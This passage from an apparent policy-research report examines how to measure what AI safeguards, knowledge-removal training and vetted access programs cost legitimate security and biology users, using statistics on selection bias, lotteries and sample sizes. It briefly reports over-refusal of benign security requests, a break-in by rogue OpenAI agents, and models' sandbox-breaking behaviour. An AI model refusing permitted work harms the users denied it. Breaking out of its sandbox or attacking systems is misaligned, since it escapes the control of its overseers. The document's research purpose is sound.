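Researchers have measured the side effects of data removal more carefully in much smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an important early study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. Rathi and Radford report that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times as resistant to attempts to train that knowledge back in as models with the best safeguards added after training.

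Shilov and colleagues report that the filter's biology classifier found 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use hazardous information in the prompt. A virologist could therefore regain some of the lost capability by supplying the relevant papers, though an attacker who has them could do the same.

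Later studies often express lost ability as a compute penalty. A 7% penalty means that a model trained on everything would reach the same level with 7% less computing power.

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Leaving out only the biology articles produced a 95% penalty on biology and a 7% penalty on the neighboring fields of medicine, chemistry and the environment. A stricter filter that also left out those fields raised their penalty to 67%, but raised the biology penalty only to 96%. Legitimate users' losses therefore depend heavily on how broadly a developer defines the hazardous subject. A broad filter resembles the wide safety margin of Fable's first biology classifier, except that the developer can't narrow the filter without more training.

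Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as a related harmless one. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed individual words and word fragments from the training data. A model trained on unfiltered data would need only 1/7,000 of the computing power to match their largest filtered model on medical text. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30.

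The filtered model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology and other subjects. That is encouraging for biologists, but multiple-choice questions are a coarse test of such small models. When the researchers measured how well models predicted the text of biology papers, removing medical text from the training data made their predictions worse, though removing individual words did less damage than removing whole documents.

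In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also tested leaving out security data. They trained 800-million-parameter models without different combinations of research on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Filtering reduced performance on the remaining material by only about 1%. But that material combines general web pages, scientific papers and code, so the loss in immunology or secure programming could be much larger than the average.

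Roland and colleagues also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more filtering reduced its performance on the removed subjects, while performance on other subjects fell only slightly at every size. Moonshot's much larger model seems to contradict this trend, but Moonshot removed the material late in training and measured a practical skill that models also learn from ordinary coding. Roland and colleagues removed it from the start and mostly measured how well models predicted text on the subject. Filtering may therefore hinder a virologist, who relies on specialized facts, more than it hinders a penetration tester.

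These results may not apply to models trained on DNA or protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats that as an open question. The DNA model Evo 2 regained some ability when researchers trained it further on the excluded viruses, but the paper notes that nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filtering.

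### Separable parameters

A developer can also train one model on everything and confine the hazardous knowledge to parameters that are easy to remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this with a 0.7-billion-parameter model, directing what it learned from 20 virology-related terms into a small part of the network. After the researchers deleted that part and retrained the model on some virology text, its prediction error was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general web text.

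Shilov and colleagues developed a refined version called selective gradient masking. In their Wikipedia experiment it works as follows:

1. A classifier labels the biology articles. The researchers treat a random 10% of the other articles as certainly harmless and leave the rest unlabeled.
2. They reserve a small part of each layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing.
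3. When the model reads a biology article, the whole network predicts the text, but only the reserved part learns from the errors. If the normal update is (g₁, g₂), with g₁ for the reserved part and g₂ for the rest, the model applies (g₁, 0).
4. When it reads a certainly harmless article, the researchers switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
5. Unlabeled articles train the whole network as usual. Because the reserved part already specializes in biology, it absorbs much of the biology that the classifier missed.
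6. After training, they set the reserved part to zero to make the public model. A copy with the reserved part intact could go to verified users.

The researchers tried several settings. These are the compute penalties for the main one and for a looser one that reserves more hidden units and lets biology articles update some shared parameters. A negative penalty is an improvement.

| Model | Biology | Neighboring fields | General knowledge |
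|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting, public copy | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Main setting, full copy | 85% | – | – |
| Looser setting, public copy | 88% | – | – |
| Looser setting, full copy | 30% | 3% | −1% |

The main setting hides biology well from standard users, but the full copy is also bad at biology. Because the training method weakens both models, a study that gave verified biologists the full copy would find little difference between them and standard users, and might wrongly conclude that removing the knowledge did little harm. The looser setting gives verified users much more, but still less than an ordinary model would. Researchers should therefore test the full copy against an ordinary model before using it to estimate what standard users lose.

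Roland and colleagues got closer to the ideal by adding a separate module for each sensitive subject. When a module was on, the model did about as well on that subject as one trained with the relevant data. Turning the module off made it resemble a model that had never seen the data. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run, so a vaccine laboratory could get a model with the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off.

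The approach still has to work in a commercial product. Roland and colleagues did not test how the modules interact with later training to follow instructions or refuse requests. They also warn that overlapping skills may be impossible to separate, and the Kimi result suggests that exploit writing and general coding overlap heavily.

### A natural experiment on knowledge removal

A developer could create a natural experiment by giving verified users a second model trained on the full data, or by switching on a module for them. The first option is expensive if it means training a large model twice. Moonshot already has a suitable pair, although verified users would gain little from the second model if it solves only two more of 21 tasks.

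Making the changes at different times lets researchers measure the effect of each. Suppose a developer lifts the classifiers for a group of verified laboratories, and the score rises from 50 to 60. Three months later, the developer switches on a virology module for half of them, and that half's score rises from 60 to 80. If the developer had made both changes on the same day, researchers would see only the combined 30-point rise in those laboratories.

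Modules would also allow the same kind of randomized test as OpenAI's outer safeguards, since a developer can switch both on or off for each task. Roland and colleagues also found that turning a module up gradually recovered its ability in steps, so a study could measure how much of the restricted knowledge a laboratory's work needs.

Companies that release model weights would have to run a vetted access program on their own servers, because anyone who downloaded the full weights could pass them on. They could delete the hazardous modules from the public download and host the full model for verified users. But some security teams choose downloadable models so that client data never leaves their own computers. These teams would have to give up that privacy to get the missing knowledge, and those that refused would drop out of the comparison.

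## How self-selection distorts comparisons of verified and standard users

People choose whether to apply for access and companies choose whom to admit, so verified users tend to differ from standard users in skill, funding and the kind of work they do. A careless researcher could mistake the effects of any of these differences for an effect of the safeguards.

### What the observed gap contains

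The observed gap in output between verified and standard users equals the effect of access on the people who have it plus the gap that would have existed if nobody had access. Statisticians call the second term selection bias.

Let Y₁ be a person's output with access and Y₀ the same person's output without it. D is 1 for verified users and 0 for standard users, and E stands for an average. In the notation of *Selection Problem*, part of an online guide to data analysis, the decomposition is:

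E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The left side is the observed gap. On the right, the first term is the effect on verified users, and the part in parentheses is the selection bias.

Here is an example with invented numbers of flaws fixed per month:

| | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users | 20 | 24 |
| Standard users | 12 | 13 |

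Researchers can observe only the 24 and the 12, because verified users have access and standard users don't. The gap between them breaks down as follows:

24 − 12 = (24 − 20) + (20 − 12) = 4 + 8

Access helps each verified user fix 4 more flaws a month. Attributing the whole gap between verified and standard users to the safeguards would put the effect at 12, three times its true size.

The other 8 come from skill and money, and the admission rules probably add to them. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with a recent credit for discovering a security flaw, so some firms get in because they are already good at the work a study would measure. According to Anthropic, an in-house team can support its application with a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year, and only companies with a security budget have one.

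### Verified users and average users

Even a study that removed all the selection bias, and correctly found an effect of 4, would overstate how much safeguards hold back the average user. In the example, standard users would fix only one more flaw a month with access. If verified users make up 10% of everyone, the average effect is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 flaws. The observed gap of 12 then has three parts:

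12 = 1.3 (average effect) + 8 (selection bias) + 2.7 (verified users' above-average gain)

This last distortion arises because the people whom safeguards hinder most have the best reason to apply. The textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* calls it heterogeneous treatment effect bias and lists it separately from selection bias.

In the student competition data from Campbell and colleagues, models refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about log analysis. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. These rates are upper bounds for models from 2024, but the ranking is plausible, and it gives malware analysts a reason to apply for verified access that log analysts don't have.

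The same problem comes up in research on office software. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a paper on Microsoft's AI assistant, warns that average benefits may differ from those of early adopters.

The effect on verified users still helps a company decide whether to keep its vetted access program, because it shows what the program gives the people in it. But to decide whether to loosen the safeguards for everyone, the company needs the average effect across all users. Multiplying verified users' gain by the total number of users would greatly exaggerate the total benefit.

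### People who never apply

Other kinds of self-selection make the safeguards look less burdensome than they are. Some of the people the safeguards hinder most never apply for verified access because they give up on the blocked work or switch to another company's model.

Those who give up may remain standard users, so standard users as a group could gain more from access than the example assumes. Suppose one in ten of them is a discouraged penetration tester who would fix 15 more flaws a month with access, while the rest would fix one more. With access, standard users would then fix an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 more flaws a month, and a study of verified users alone would miss this potential gain.

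The AI company Hugging Face was a standard user that found a substitute. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), safeguards on commercial models blocked the real attack commands and exploit code it had to submit to analyze the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

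Estimates of how much the safeguards hindered Hugging Face depend on which work a study counts. A study limited to work done with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would record the whole analysis as lost, while a study of all the company's work would find a much smaller loss, perhaps only the time it took to switch and any difference in quality between the models. The broader count better measures harm to the user because it includes work done with the next best tool. But it can't show how much help the safeguards withheld, since a good substitute can make even a very strict safeguard look harmless.

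Substitutes may also improve quickly. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones. But using them well can take skill. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security firm Aisle combines proprietary models with open-source ones that it has trained on its own expertise. The article also reports that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered attacks. An expert team may therefore lose less from a block than a small company, even if the team is blocked more often.

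These effects don't cancel out in any predictable way, so a simple comparison could overstate or understate the harm to legitimate users.

### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

A study of a university health program shows how misleading it can be to compare volunteers with everyone else. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) compares people who joined the program with people who didn't, and also reports a randomized trial in the same workforce.

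The researchers invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to take part, and 4,834 enrolled by completing a survey. They randomly offered the program to 3,300 of them and barred the other 1,534 from joining. The program consisted of a health screening, an online questionnaire about health risks, and activities such as exercise classes, with paid time off and cash rewards. In the first year, 56% of those offered the program completed both the screening and the questionnaire, and the researchers counted them as participants.

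The ordinary comparison is between participants and people who received an offer but didn't take it up. The randomized one compares everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't, then adjusts for the share who took part.

| First-year outcome | Participants minus nonparticipants | Effect of participating, from the randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly medical spending | −$137.30 | +$17.70 |
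| Monthly medical spending, adjusted for many personal characteristics | −$103.80 | +$52.30 |
| Days per year at the campus gym | +3.5 | −0.1 |
| Share who ran in a local race | +5.9 points | +0.3 points |

The randomized trial found no clear effect on any of these outcomes, whereas the ordinary comparison of participants with nonparticipants would put the program's savings at over $1,600 per participant per year. Most of that apparent saving predated the program, because participants were already spending about $115 a month less than nonparticipants before it began.

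A few very large medical bills make the spending estimates imprecise. After capping the most extreme bills, Jones and colleagues estimated that the effect of offering the program on monthly spending was between a $21 saving and a $55 increase per person. Even with that uncertainty, savings as large as those in the ordinary comparison are unlikely. The race results are more precise and support the same conclusion. Reif told the Illinois News Bureau that many earlier studies had probably found benefits only because of who took part.

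Participants at Illinois were healthier than non-participants by some measures, but had taken slightly more sick leave and were less likely to work over 50 hours a week. The direction of selection bias therefore depended on the outcome, and the same may be true in vetted access programs. A well-funded security team may confirm more flaws than other teams when it tests clients' software, but find fewer in its own code because it has already fixed most of them.

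Vetted access differs from the wellness program, which apparently did almost nothing for the outcomes in the table. Looser safeguards clearly help with some tasks, such as the simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench, so they probably cause some of the gap between verified and standard users.

Jones and colleagues suggest that smokers and people with high medical costs may have stayed away from the wellness program, even though they might have benefited most. In vetted access programs, by contrast, people who lose a lot of work to blocked requests have a strong reason to apply.

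Measurement was also easier at Illinois because the university had gym records for all employees and insurance claims for about two thirds of them, whether or not they joined the program. No similar records cover the work of security teams that use several companies' models.

### Matching and comparisons with a user's own past

In matching, researchers pair each verified user with a standard user who looked similar before the program. For security teams, they could match on size, budget, certifications and the number of flaws confirmed in the previous year. They should also match on how often safeguards blocked each team, since that influences who applies. Some teams may have records of this, because Cisco's threat research group, Talos, advises organizations to monitor how often models refuse their requests.

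Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The Illinois researchers adjusted for earlier medical spending, age, pay and dozens of survey answers, which is more data than a study of vetted access would probably have. This reduced the misleading spending gap by only about a quarter, from $137 to $104. Matching also doesn't explain why one of two apparently identical teams applied and the other didn't. If the standard team didn't apply because it already had a good substitute, comparing the two would understate how much the safeguards hinder a team without one.

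Comparing each user with their own past controls for lasting differences in skill and funding, but people often apply at unusual times. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program, days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Comparing Hugging Face's work just before and after admission would mostly measure its recovery from the attack.

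Suppose a team normally fixes 20 flaws a month but fixes only 5 during a month when a break-in prompts it to apply for verified access. The next month, with access and no emergency, it fixes 24. Its output seems to have risen by 19, but access accounts for only 4. Using the previous year as the baseline would make the estimate less sensitive to one bad month. A difference-in-differences comparison with standard users would help only if those users had been through similar emergencies.

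### Lotteries among eligible applicants

A lottery removes selection bias. If a company draws names at random from its qualified applicants, winners and losers should, on average, start out equally skilled and equally hindered by safeguards, so any later gap between them reflects access or chance.

Microsoft and its customers have already assigned scarce AI licenses at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 66 large firms that could each buy at most 300 licenses for Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Each firm agreed to set aside at least 50 licenses and assign them at random among at least twice as many workers. Over six months, the half of the 7,137 workers who got access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the half who didn't.

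A large security firm could run a similar lottery with Red Team Access. Anthropic allows at most 75 users per organization, all from the team named in the application. A firm with 120 testers on that team could draw 75 names and compare them with the remaining 45, who would have the same employer and similar clients. The main risk is that testers without access would pass blocked tasks to colleagues who have it. This would raise the winners' counts and lower the losers', making access look more valuable than it is.

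Anthropic could avoid this by choosing whole firms by lottery. But the firms not chosen might join OpenAI's program, and the study would then measure only the advantage of Anthropic's access over OpenAI's.

Under either kind of lottery, the participants would still be people who wanted access and qualified for it, not average users. The result would therefore provide little evidence about how much safeguards hinder everyone else.

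People can also distort an experiment by refusing to join it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, paid 57 open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers who had been in an earlier study and 4% less among new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers.

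This problem is more serious for experiments that remove access people already have. If OpenAI asked existing members to work with the safeguards switched back on for a random half of their tasks, the members who depended most on access would be the most likely to refuse or to keep their hardest tasks out of the experiment. A lottery for new places takes nothing away from applicants who lose, since they would have had the standard safeguards anyway. Applicants who urgently need access might still skip the lottery if a competitor offered it sooner.

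### Randomized invitations to apply

To learn about people who don't normally apply, a company can invite a random group of eligible standard users to apply. The invitation might include a partly completed application and help with the paperwork. Everyone else could still apply in the usual way, so the company wouldn't deny anyone access for the sake of the study.

Most people will ignore the invitation, and those who accept will again be a self-selected group. Researchers therefore compare everyone they invited, including those who never applied, with everyone they didn't. They then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in uptake:

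effect of access = (average output if invited − average output if not) ÷ (share with access if invited − share with access if not)

Suppose a company invites 5,000 of 10,000 eligible users, and 12% of the invited group get access, compared with 2% of the others. The invited group fixes an average of 12.4 flaws a month and the others fix 12.1. These numbers are invented. The estimated effect is:

(12.4 − 12.1) ÷ (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.3 ÷ 0.10 = 3 flaws a month

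The invitation gave access to an extra 10% of the group. If it changed output only by giving these people access, they account for the whole difference of 0.3 flaws per group member, which is an average of 3 flaws for each person who gained access.

The estimate applies only to people who got access because of the invitation. It doesn't cover the most eager 2%, who would have joined anyway, or the 88% who stayed out despite being invited. The most eager applicants probably gain the most from access, so this estimate should be closer to the effect on an average user than one based on existing verified users. It could still be too high if the people who stayed out had little use for access.

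The Illinois study used the same arithmetic. Average medical spending was $10.80 a month higher among people offered a place, and 56% of them took part, compared with none of the control group. Dividing $10.80 by 0.56 gives about $19 a month per participant. The published figure is $17.70, probably because participation was slightly higher among the employees whose insurance claims the researchers could see.

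The calculation depends on what counts as uptake. Dillon and colleagues counted workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and estimated that regular use saved 3.6 hours a week on email. The ratio of 1.3 to 3.6 implies that offering a license raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. But workers who used Copilot less often may have saved some time too, and the formula includes their savings in the estimate for regular users, so the 3.6 hours may be too high.

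Researchers studying vetted access programs would face the same choice, since approval doesn't guarantee use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba, found that 17.9% of those given an AI assistant never used it, while 6.2% used it in every assigned chat. Counting everyone with approval as a user would estimate the effect of having access, which is smaller than the effect of using it. Either estimate can be useful if researchers decide in advance which one they want.

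The invitation must also affect output only through access. If it came with free credits or advice on finding flaws, people who never applied might improve too, and the formula would wrongly attribute their gains to those who did apply.

Low uptake also makes the estimate imprecise. If output varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 flaws a month, the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.2. Dividing both by 0.10 gives an effect of 3 flaws with a standard error of 2. More help with the application would raise uptake, and adjusting for each user's earlier output would reduce the noise.

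### Withholding access from qualified defenders

Many security professionals would object to any study that keeps a useful tool from qualified defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter in June against the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). After the break-in at Hugging Face, its co-founder Clement Delangue argued that all defenders need more powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". Saxe likewise wants advanced security capabilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse. On this view, a hospital that lost an access lottery and was then attacked would have been harmed for the sake of someone else's research.

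A company with too few places has to choose among applicants somehow, and a lottery need not reduce the number of places. Anthropic already has a queue for Red Team Access. First come, first served favors firms with staff to spare for paperwork, and choosing by reputation favors well-known firms. Neither method reliably gives access to the firms that would use it to prevent the most harm. A lottery gives a small qualified firm the same chance as a famous one, and it also produces evidence that could justify opening more places.

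This reply works only if places are scarce. A company can copy software almost for free, so the limits on access are the time needed to review applicants and the risk the company will accept. Critics can fairly ask whether it should hire more reviewers instead of drawing lots. The reply also fails for Anthropic's Defense Access, which has no default limit on users. Turning away qualified defenders there would withhold access purely for the study, so randomized invitations are the better choice.

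Even when places are scarce, some applicants have a much stronger claim than others. The company should immediately admit any organization that is under attack, without a lottery. It could then rank the remaining applicants by need and draw lots only among those whose needs its reviewers can't confidently tell apart. The study would no longer measure how much access helps in an emergency, where safeguards may do the most harm to defenders, but nobody would have to wait for urgent help because of a random draw.

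## Small cohorts and unpublished results

Even a fair lottery for access leaves chance differences between winners and losers. In a small group, one exceptional tester or one bad month can outweigh the effect of access. Most vetted access programs are small, and the companies that run them publish only part of what they know about the results.

### How many users a study needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Suppose each group has n independent users, their monthly output has a standard deviation of σ, and access raises the average by δ. The required n follows in four steps:

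1. The average of n users has variance σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).
2. To keep false alarms at 5%, researchers treat a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. The observed difference varies around the true one. For it to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
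4. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

If the number of flaws each tester confirms per month has a standard deviation of 10 and access adds 3, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations. Each group then needs 15.7 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175 users. An effect half that size would need four times as many, about 700.

The average effect of verified access shrinks when the verified group includes people who never run into a block. According to Anthropic, access on its Team plans covers every user in the organization, and in the two upper tiers of the Cyber Verification Program every Claude Console administrator takes up a seat. If half of the verified users do no restricted work, the average effect is half as large as it is among those who do.

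Records of users' earlier work reduce the number of users a study requires. If users' output before the study has a correlation of 0.7 with their output during it, adjusting for the earlier output removes 49% of the variance (0.7²), so the required sample falls from 175 users per group to about 89.

### Colleagues resemble one another

Testers at one firm share managers, tools and clients, so 75 of them provide less information than 75 testers at different firms. The within-organization correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in output that comes from differences between organizations. When whole organizations either have access or don't, the required number of users grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

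1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, m is the number of users per organization. With 75 users, the cap for Red Team Access, and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 74 × 0.1 = 8.4. The requirement rises from 175 users per group to about 1,470, or 20 full organizations. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and at 0.05, 11 organizations per group would be enough.

With a correlation of 0.1 between users in the same organization, an organization with every seat filled provides about as much information as nine independent users, and unlimited seats would raise that only to ten. Researchers should therefore recruit more organizations rather than more people in each. With 10 testers per organization, each group would need 34 organizations but only 340 testers.

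If a lottery assigns access within each firm, the resemblance between colleagues helps, because their shared circumstances cancel out when users with access are compared to those without. The requirement falls to 175 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 158 users per group, which three firms with 120 testers each could supply.

### What the existing programs could detect

The table shows the formula's results for group sizes that companies have announced, assuming a comparison group of the same size. Each organization counts as one observation, so the effects are in standard deviations of output between organizations.

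| Group | Organizations | Smallest effect with 80% power | Share of the comparison group that an average member would then outperform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's drug development partners | 6 | 1.6 | 95% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber partners in June | about 30 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Project Glasswing at launch | about 50 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Project Glasswing after its expansion | about 200 | 0.28 | 61% |
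| Teams in OpenAI's April expansion | "hundreds", taken as 300 | 0.23 | 59% |

The real threshold is somewhat higher for the smallest groups, because six organizations are too few to estimate the spread well. Accounts of Glasswing's size also differ. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) gives about 150 organizations, which matches neither Glasswing figure in the table.

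Small groups are enough to detect large effects. If a safeguard stops every attempt at a task and verified users complete most of theirs, a few dozen attempts will show the difference. Broader outcomes, such as all the work a team finishes in a month, require larger groups because access affects only part of the total. Only OpenAI's lower tier, with thousands of individual members, is clearly large enough to reveal a modest effect on these outcomes.

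The size of the biology groups is harder to establish because Anthropic announced the first participants in its life sciences program without saying how many there were.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 13 of 16 participants in a task on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A group this small can establish little. If the participants were independent, a 95% interval for that share would run from 57% to 93%. But some worked in teams, and teammates probably gave similar answers, which would make the interval wider. Participants were also guessing how they would have done without Mythos, and a comparison group could have shown whether they were right.

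### Rare and valuable findings

These calculations assume that no single result dominates the average, but in security and drug research, one discovery can be worth more than everything else a group produces in a year.

Suppose a tester's ordinary work is worth $5,000 a month, and each tester also has a 1 in 200 chance each month of finding a flaw worth $1 million. The true average is $10,000 a month per tester, half of it from the rare finds. In a group of 100 testers, there is a 61% chance that nobody makes such a find in a given month, in which case researchers measure an average of $5,000. With one such find, they measure $15,000, and no number of finds produces a monthly average of exactly $10,000.

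If access doubled a tester's monthly chance of a rare find to 1 in 100, it would add as much value as all the ordinary work. Yet detecting that change in the number of rare finds would take about 4,700 tester-months in each group, or nearly four years with 100 testers per group. If the largest finds are even more extreme, each new one can change the estimated variance so much that the sample size formula becomes unreliable.

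Researchers can cap extreme values, as Jones and colleagues did with medical bills, to get a stable estimate of the effect on ordinary work. Capping alone would hide the rare finds, which may be the main benefit of access, so researchers should also list these separately, with the number of tester-months that produced them.

### Reasons for withholding results

Companies have several legitimate reasons to keep results private, but few of these reasons cover totals.

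| Reason | What it justifies | What a company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw has no patch yet | Delaying the details | The number of flaws by severity |
| Customer confidentiality | Lasting silence about names, code and unpublished research | Totals across members |
| The company kept no data | Silence about what users asked | Block counts, if it keeps a running tally |
| Biosecurity | Lasting silence about dangerous methods and gaps in the classifiers | Applications, admissions and block rates by broad field |
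| Commercial interest | A short delay, for instance until a patent filing | All of the above |

A security embargo can be temporary because the danger mostly passes once people install the patch. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous stays dangerous, so biosecurity can justify never publishing the details. A list of the biology requests that a classifier lets through would help attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, but the number of biologists who applied for access would not.

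Data retention is partly a technical limit on what can be studied. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists reducing false positives among the purposes of Anthropic's 30-day retention. But Anthropic keeps no text from customers with an exemption, and customers who adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may soon store their data in cloud infrastructure they control. These customers probably do some of the most sensitive work, so a study limited to text Anthropic retains would underrepresent them.

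Commercial interest is the weakest reason for not publishing results, especially when a company has already announced a success. In June, Anthropic announced that a model trained by Mythos 5 had outperformed one published in *Science* while being 100 times smaller, and said it intended to publish the results in the coming months. A company may need time to write up its evidence, but outsiders should give the claim little weight until it does.

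### How selective publication misleads

Suppose access changes the output of 200 members by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. If the gains follow a bell curve, about 80 members get less done with access than without it. The best tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the middle, so the 20 most successful members gain:

5% + 1.755 × 20% ≈ 40%

A company could publish 20 accurate success stories and make the benefit look eight times as large as it is.

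Measurement error widens the gap. If each member's measured gain included a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 20 best results would average about 55%, but those members' true gains would average about 30%. Measuring those members again would then seem to show a decline even if nothing had changed.

Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose access has a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and several companies each test it with 30 independent users per group. Each study has only a 21% chance of a statistically significant result, which requires a measured effect of at least 0.51. If companies publish only significant gains, every published figure will be at least 1.7 times the true effect.

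A company that wants to publish case studies could pick the members at random before it knows their results. With 10 random members from the first example, the average gain would usually fall within about 12 percentage points of the true 5%. That estimate is imprecise, but as likely to be too low as too high.

### What companies publish

Anthropic often reports changes in blocks as percentages. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two fields, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

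Without the starting rates, readers can't tell from these percentages how many blocks users were spared. A 55% fall from 20 blocks per thousand requests would spare users 11 blocks per thousand, while the same fall from 2 would spare them about one. Anthropic's announcement of the August biology update also gives the 85% fall without a starting rate.

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, is at least an absolute rate. But The Hacker News (2026) points out that it includes every fallback, even the ones Anthropic intended, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that had a false positive.

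The system card for Fable 5.1 comes closer to what researchers need because it charts block rates for defensive coding and for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic sampled the traffic for the vulnerability chart from its monitoring probes, so the sample may contain more suspicious-looking requests than security teams normally send.

Success stories are harder to interpret. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding Firefox vulnerabilities. An unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Pogorelec doesn't give the number of bugs, or say how many the other models found that Mythos missed. If they found many, the firm might do best by using several models.

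Survey respondents can also exaggerate. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI, and the average answer was about fourfold. But the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up less than twofold. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspects the staff's answers were too high.

Published counts of people are rarer than counts of blocks. Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program, for example, has no numbers for applicants, rejections or members. The Fable 5.1 card breaks down block rates by type of task, not by profession, so a malware analyst can't look up how often colleagues run into blocks. Some of these figures may be in other company documents, such as transparency reports, but readers need them next to the claims they help interpret.

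### A minimum public report

Each quarter, a company could publish a short, useful report of its applications and admissions, its blocks per thousand requests, and the results of a replay test.

For each tier, the company would report how many applications it received, admitted and rejected, how many were withdrawn, the typical wait, and how many people used their access. If it admits 900 of 1,000 applicants, its screening adds little to the selection that already occurs when people decide whether to apply. If it admits only 100, the verified users are a handpicked group. Admission rates for each kind of evidence should stay private, because they would show impostors which documents work best. The company should also combine very small groups. If a tier had four members and only one ran a power grid, a separate line for energy companies would reveal that member's results.

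Companies should break down blocks per thousand requests by field and kind of work, with separate rates for verified and standard users. A company can count blocks without keeping the text of any request. It could ask a random sample of users about their professions instead of inferring them from conversations. Quarterly rates for broad fields would reveal little to attackers, though weekly rates for narrow topics might help them find weak spots.

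Unlike block rates alone, the replay test would measure whether a blocked request was harmless and whether the fallback model answered it just as well.

### The replay test

In a replay test, the company runs a random sample of blocked requests again, with and without the safeguards:

1. It draws the sample from the past month's blocked requests, before the 30-day retention period ends.
2. Reviewers decide which requests were harmless before they see any answers. For cybersecurity, they could start from the framework in which Anthropic explains what Fable blocks.
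3. The company runs each harmless request on Fable, with its usual fallback, and on Mythos. Both start from the same point in the conversation and have the same files.
4. Experts grade the two answers in random order, without model names or fallback notices. For code, automated tests can do part of the grading.
5. The company publishes the share of blocked requests that were harmless, the average difference in grades and the margin of error.

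This needs far fewer observations than a study of users, because each request serves as its own comparison. Suppose that out of 500 harmless requests, Mythos completes 80% and Fable's fallback 60%. If only Mythos succeeds on 25% of them and only the fallback on 5%, the standard error of the 20-point difference is:

√((0.25 + 0.05 − 0.20²) / 500) ≈ 2.3 points

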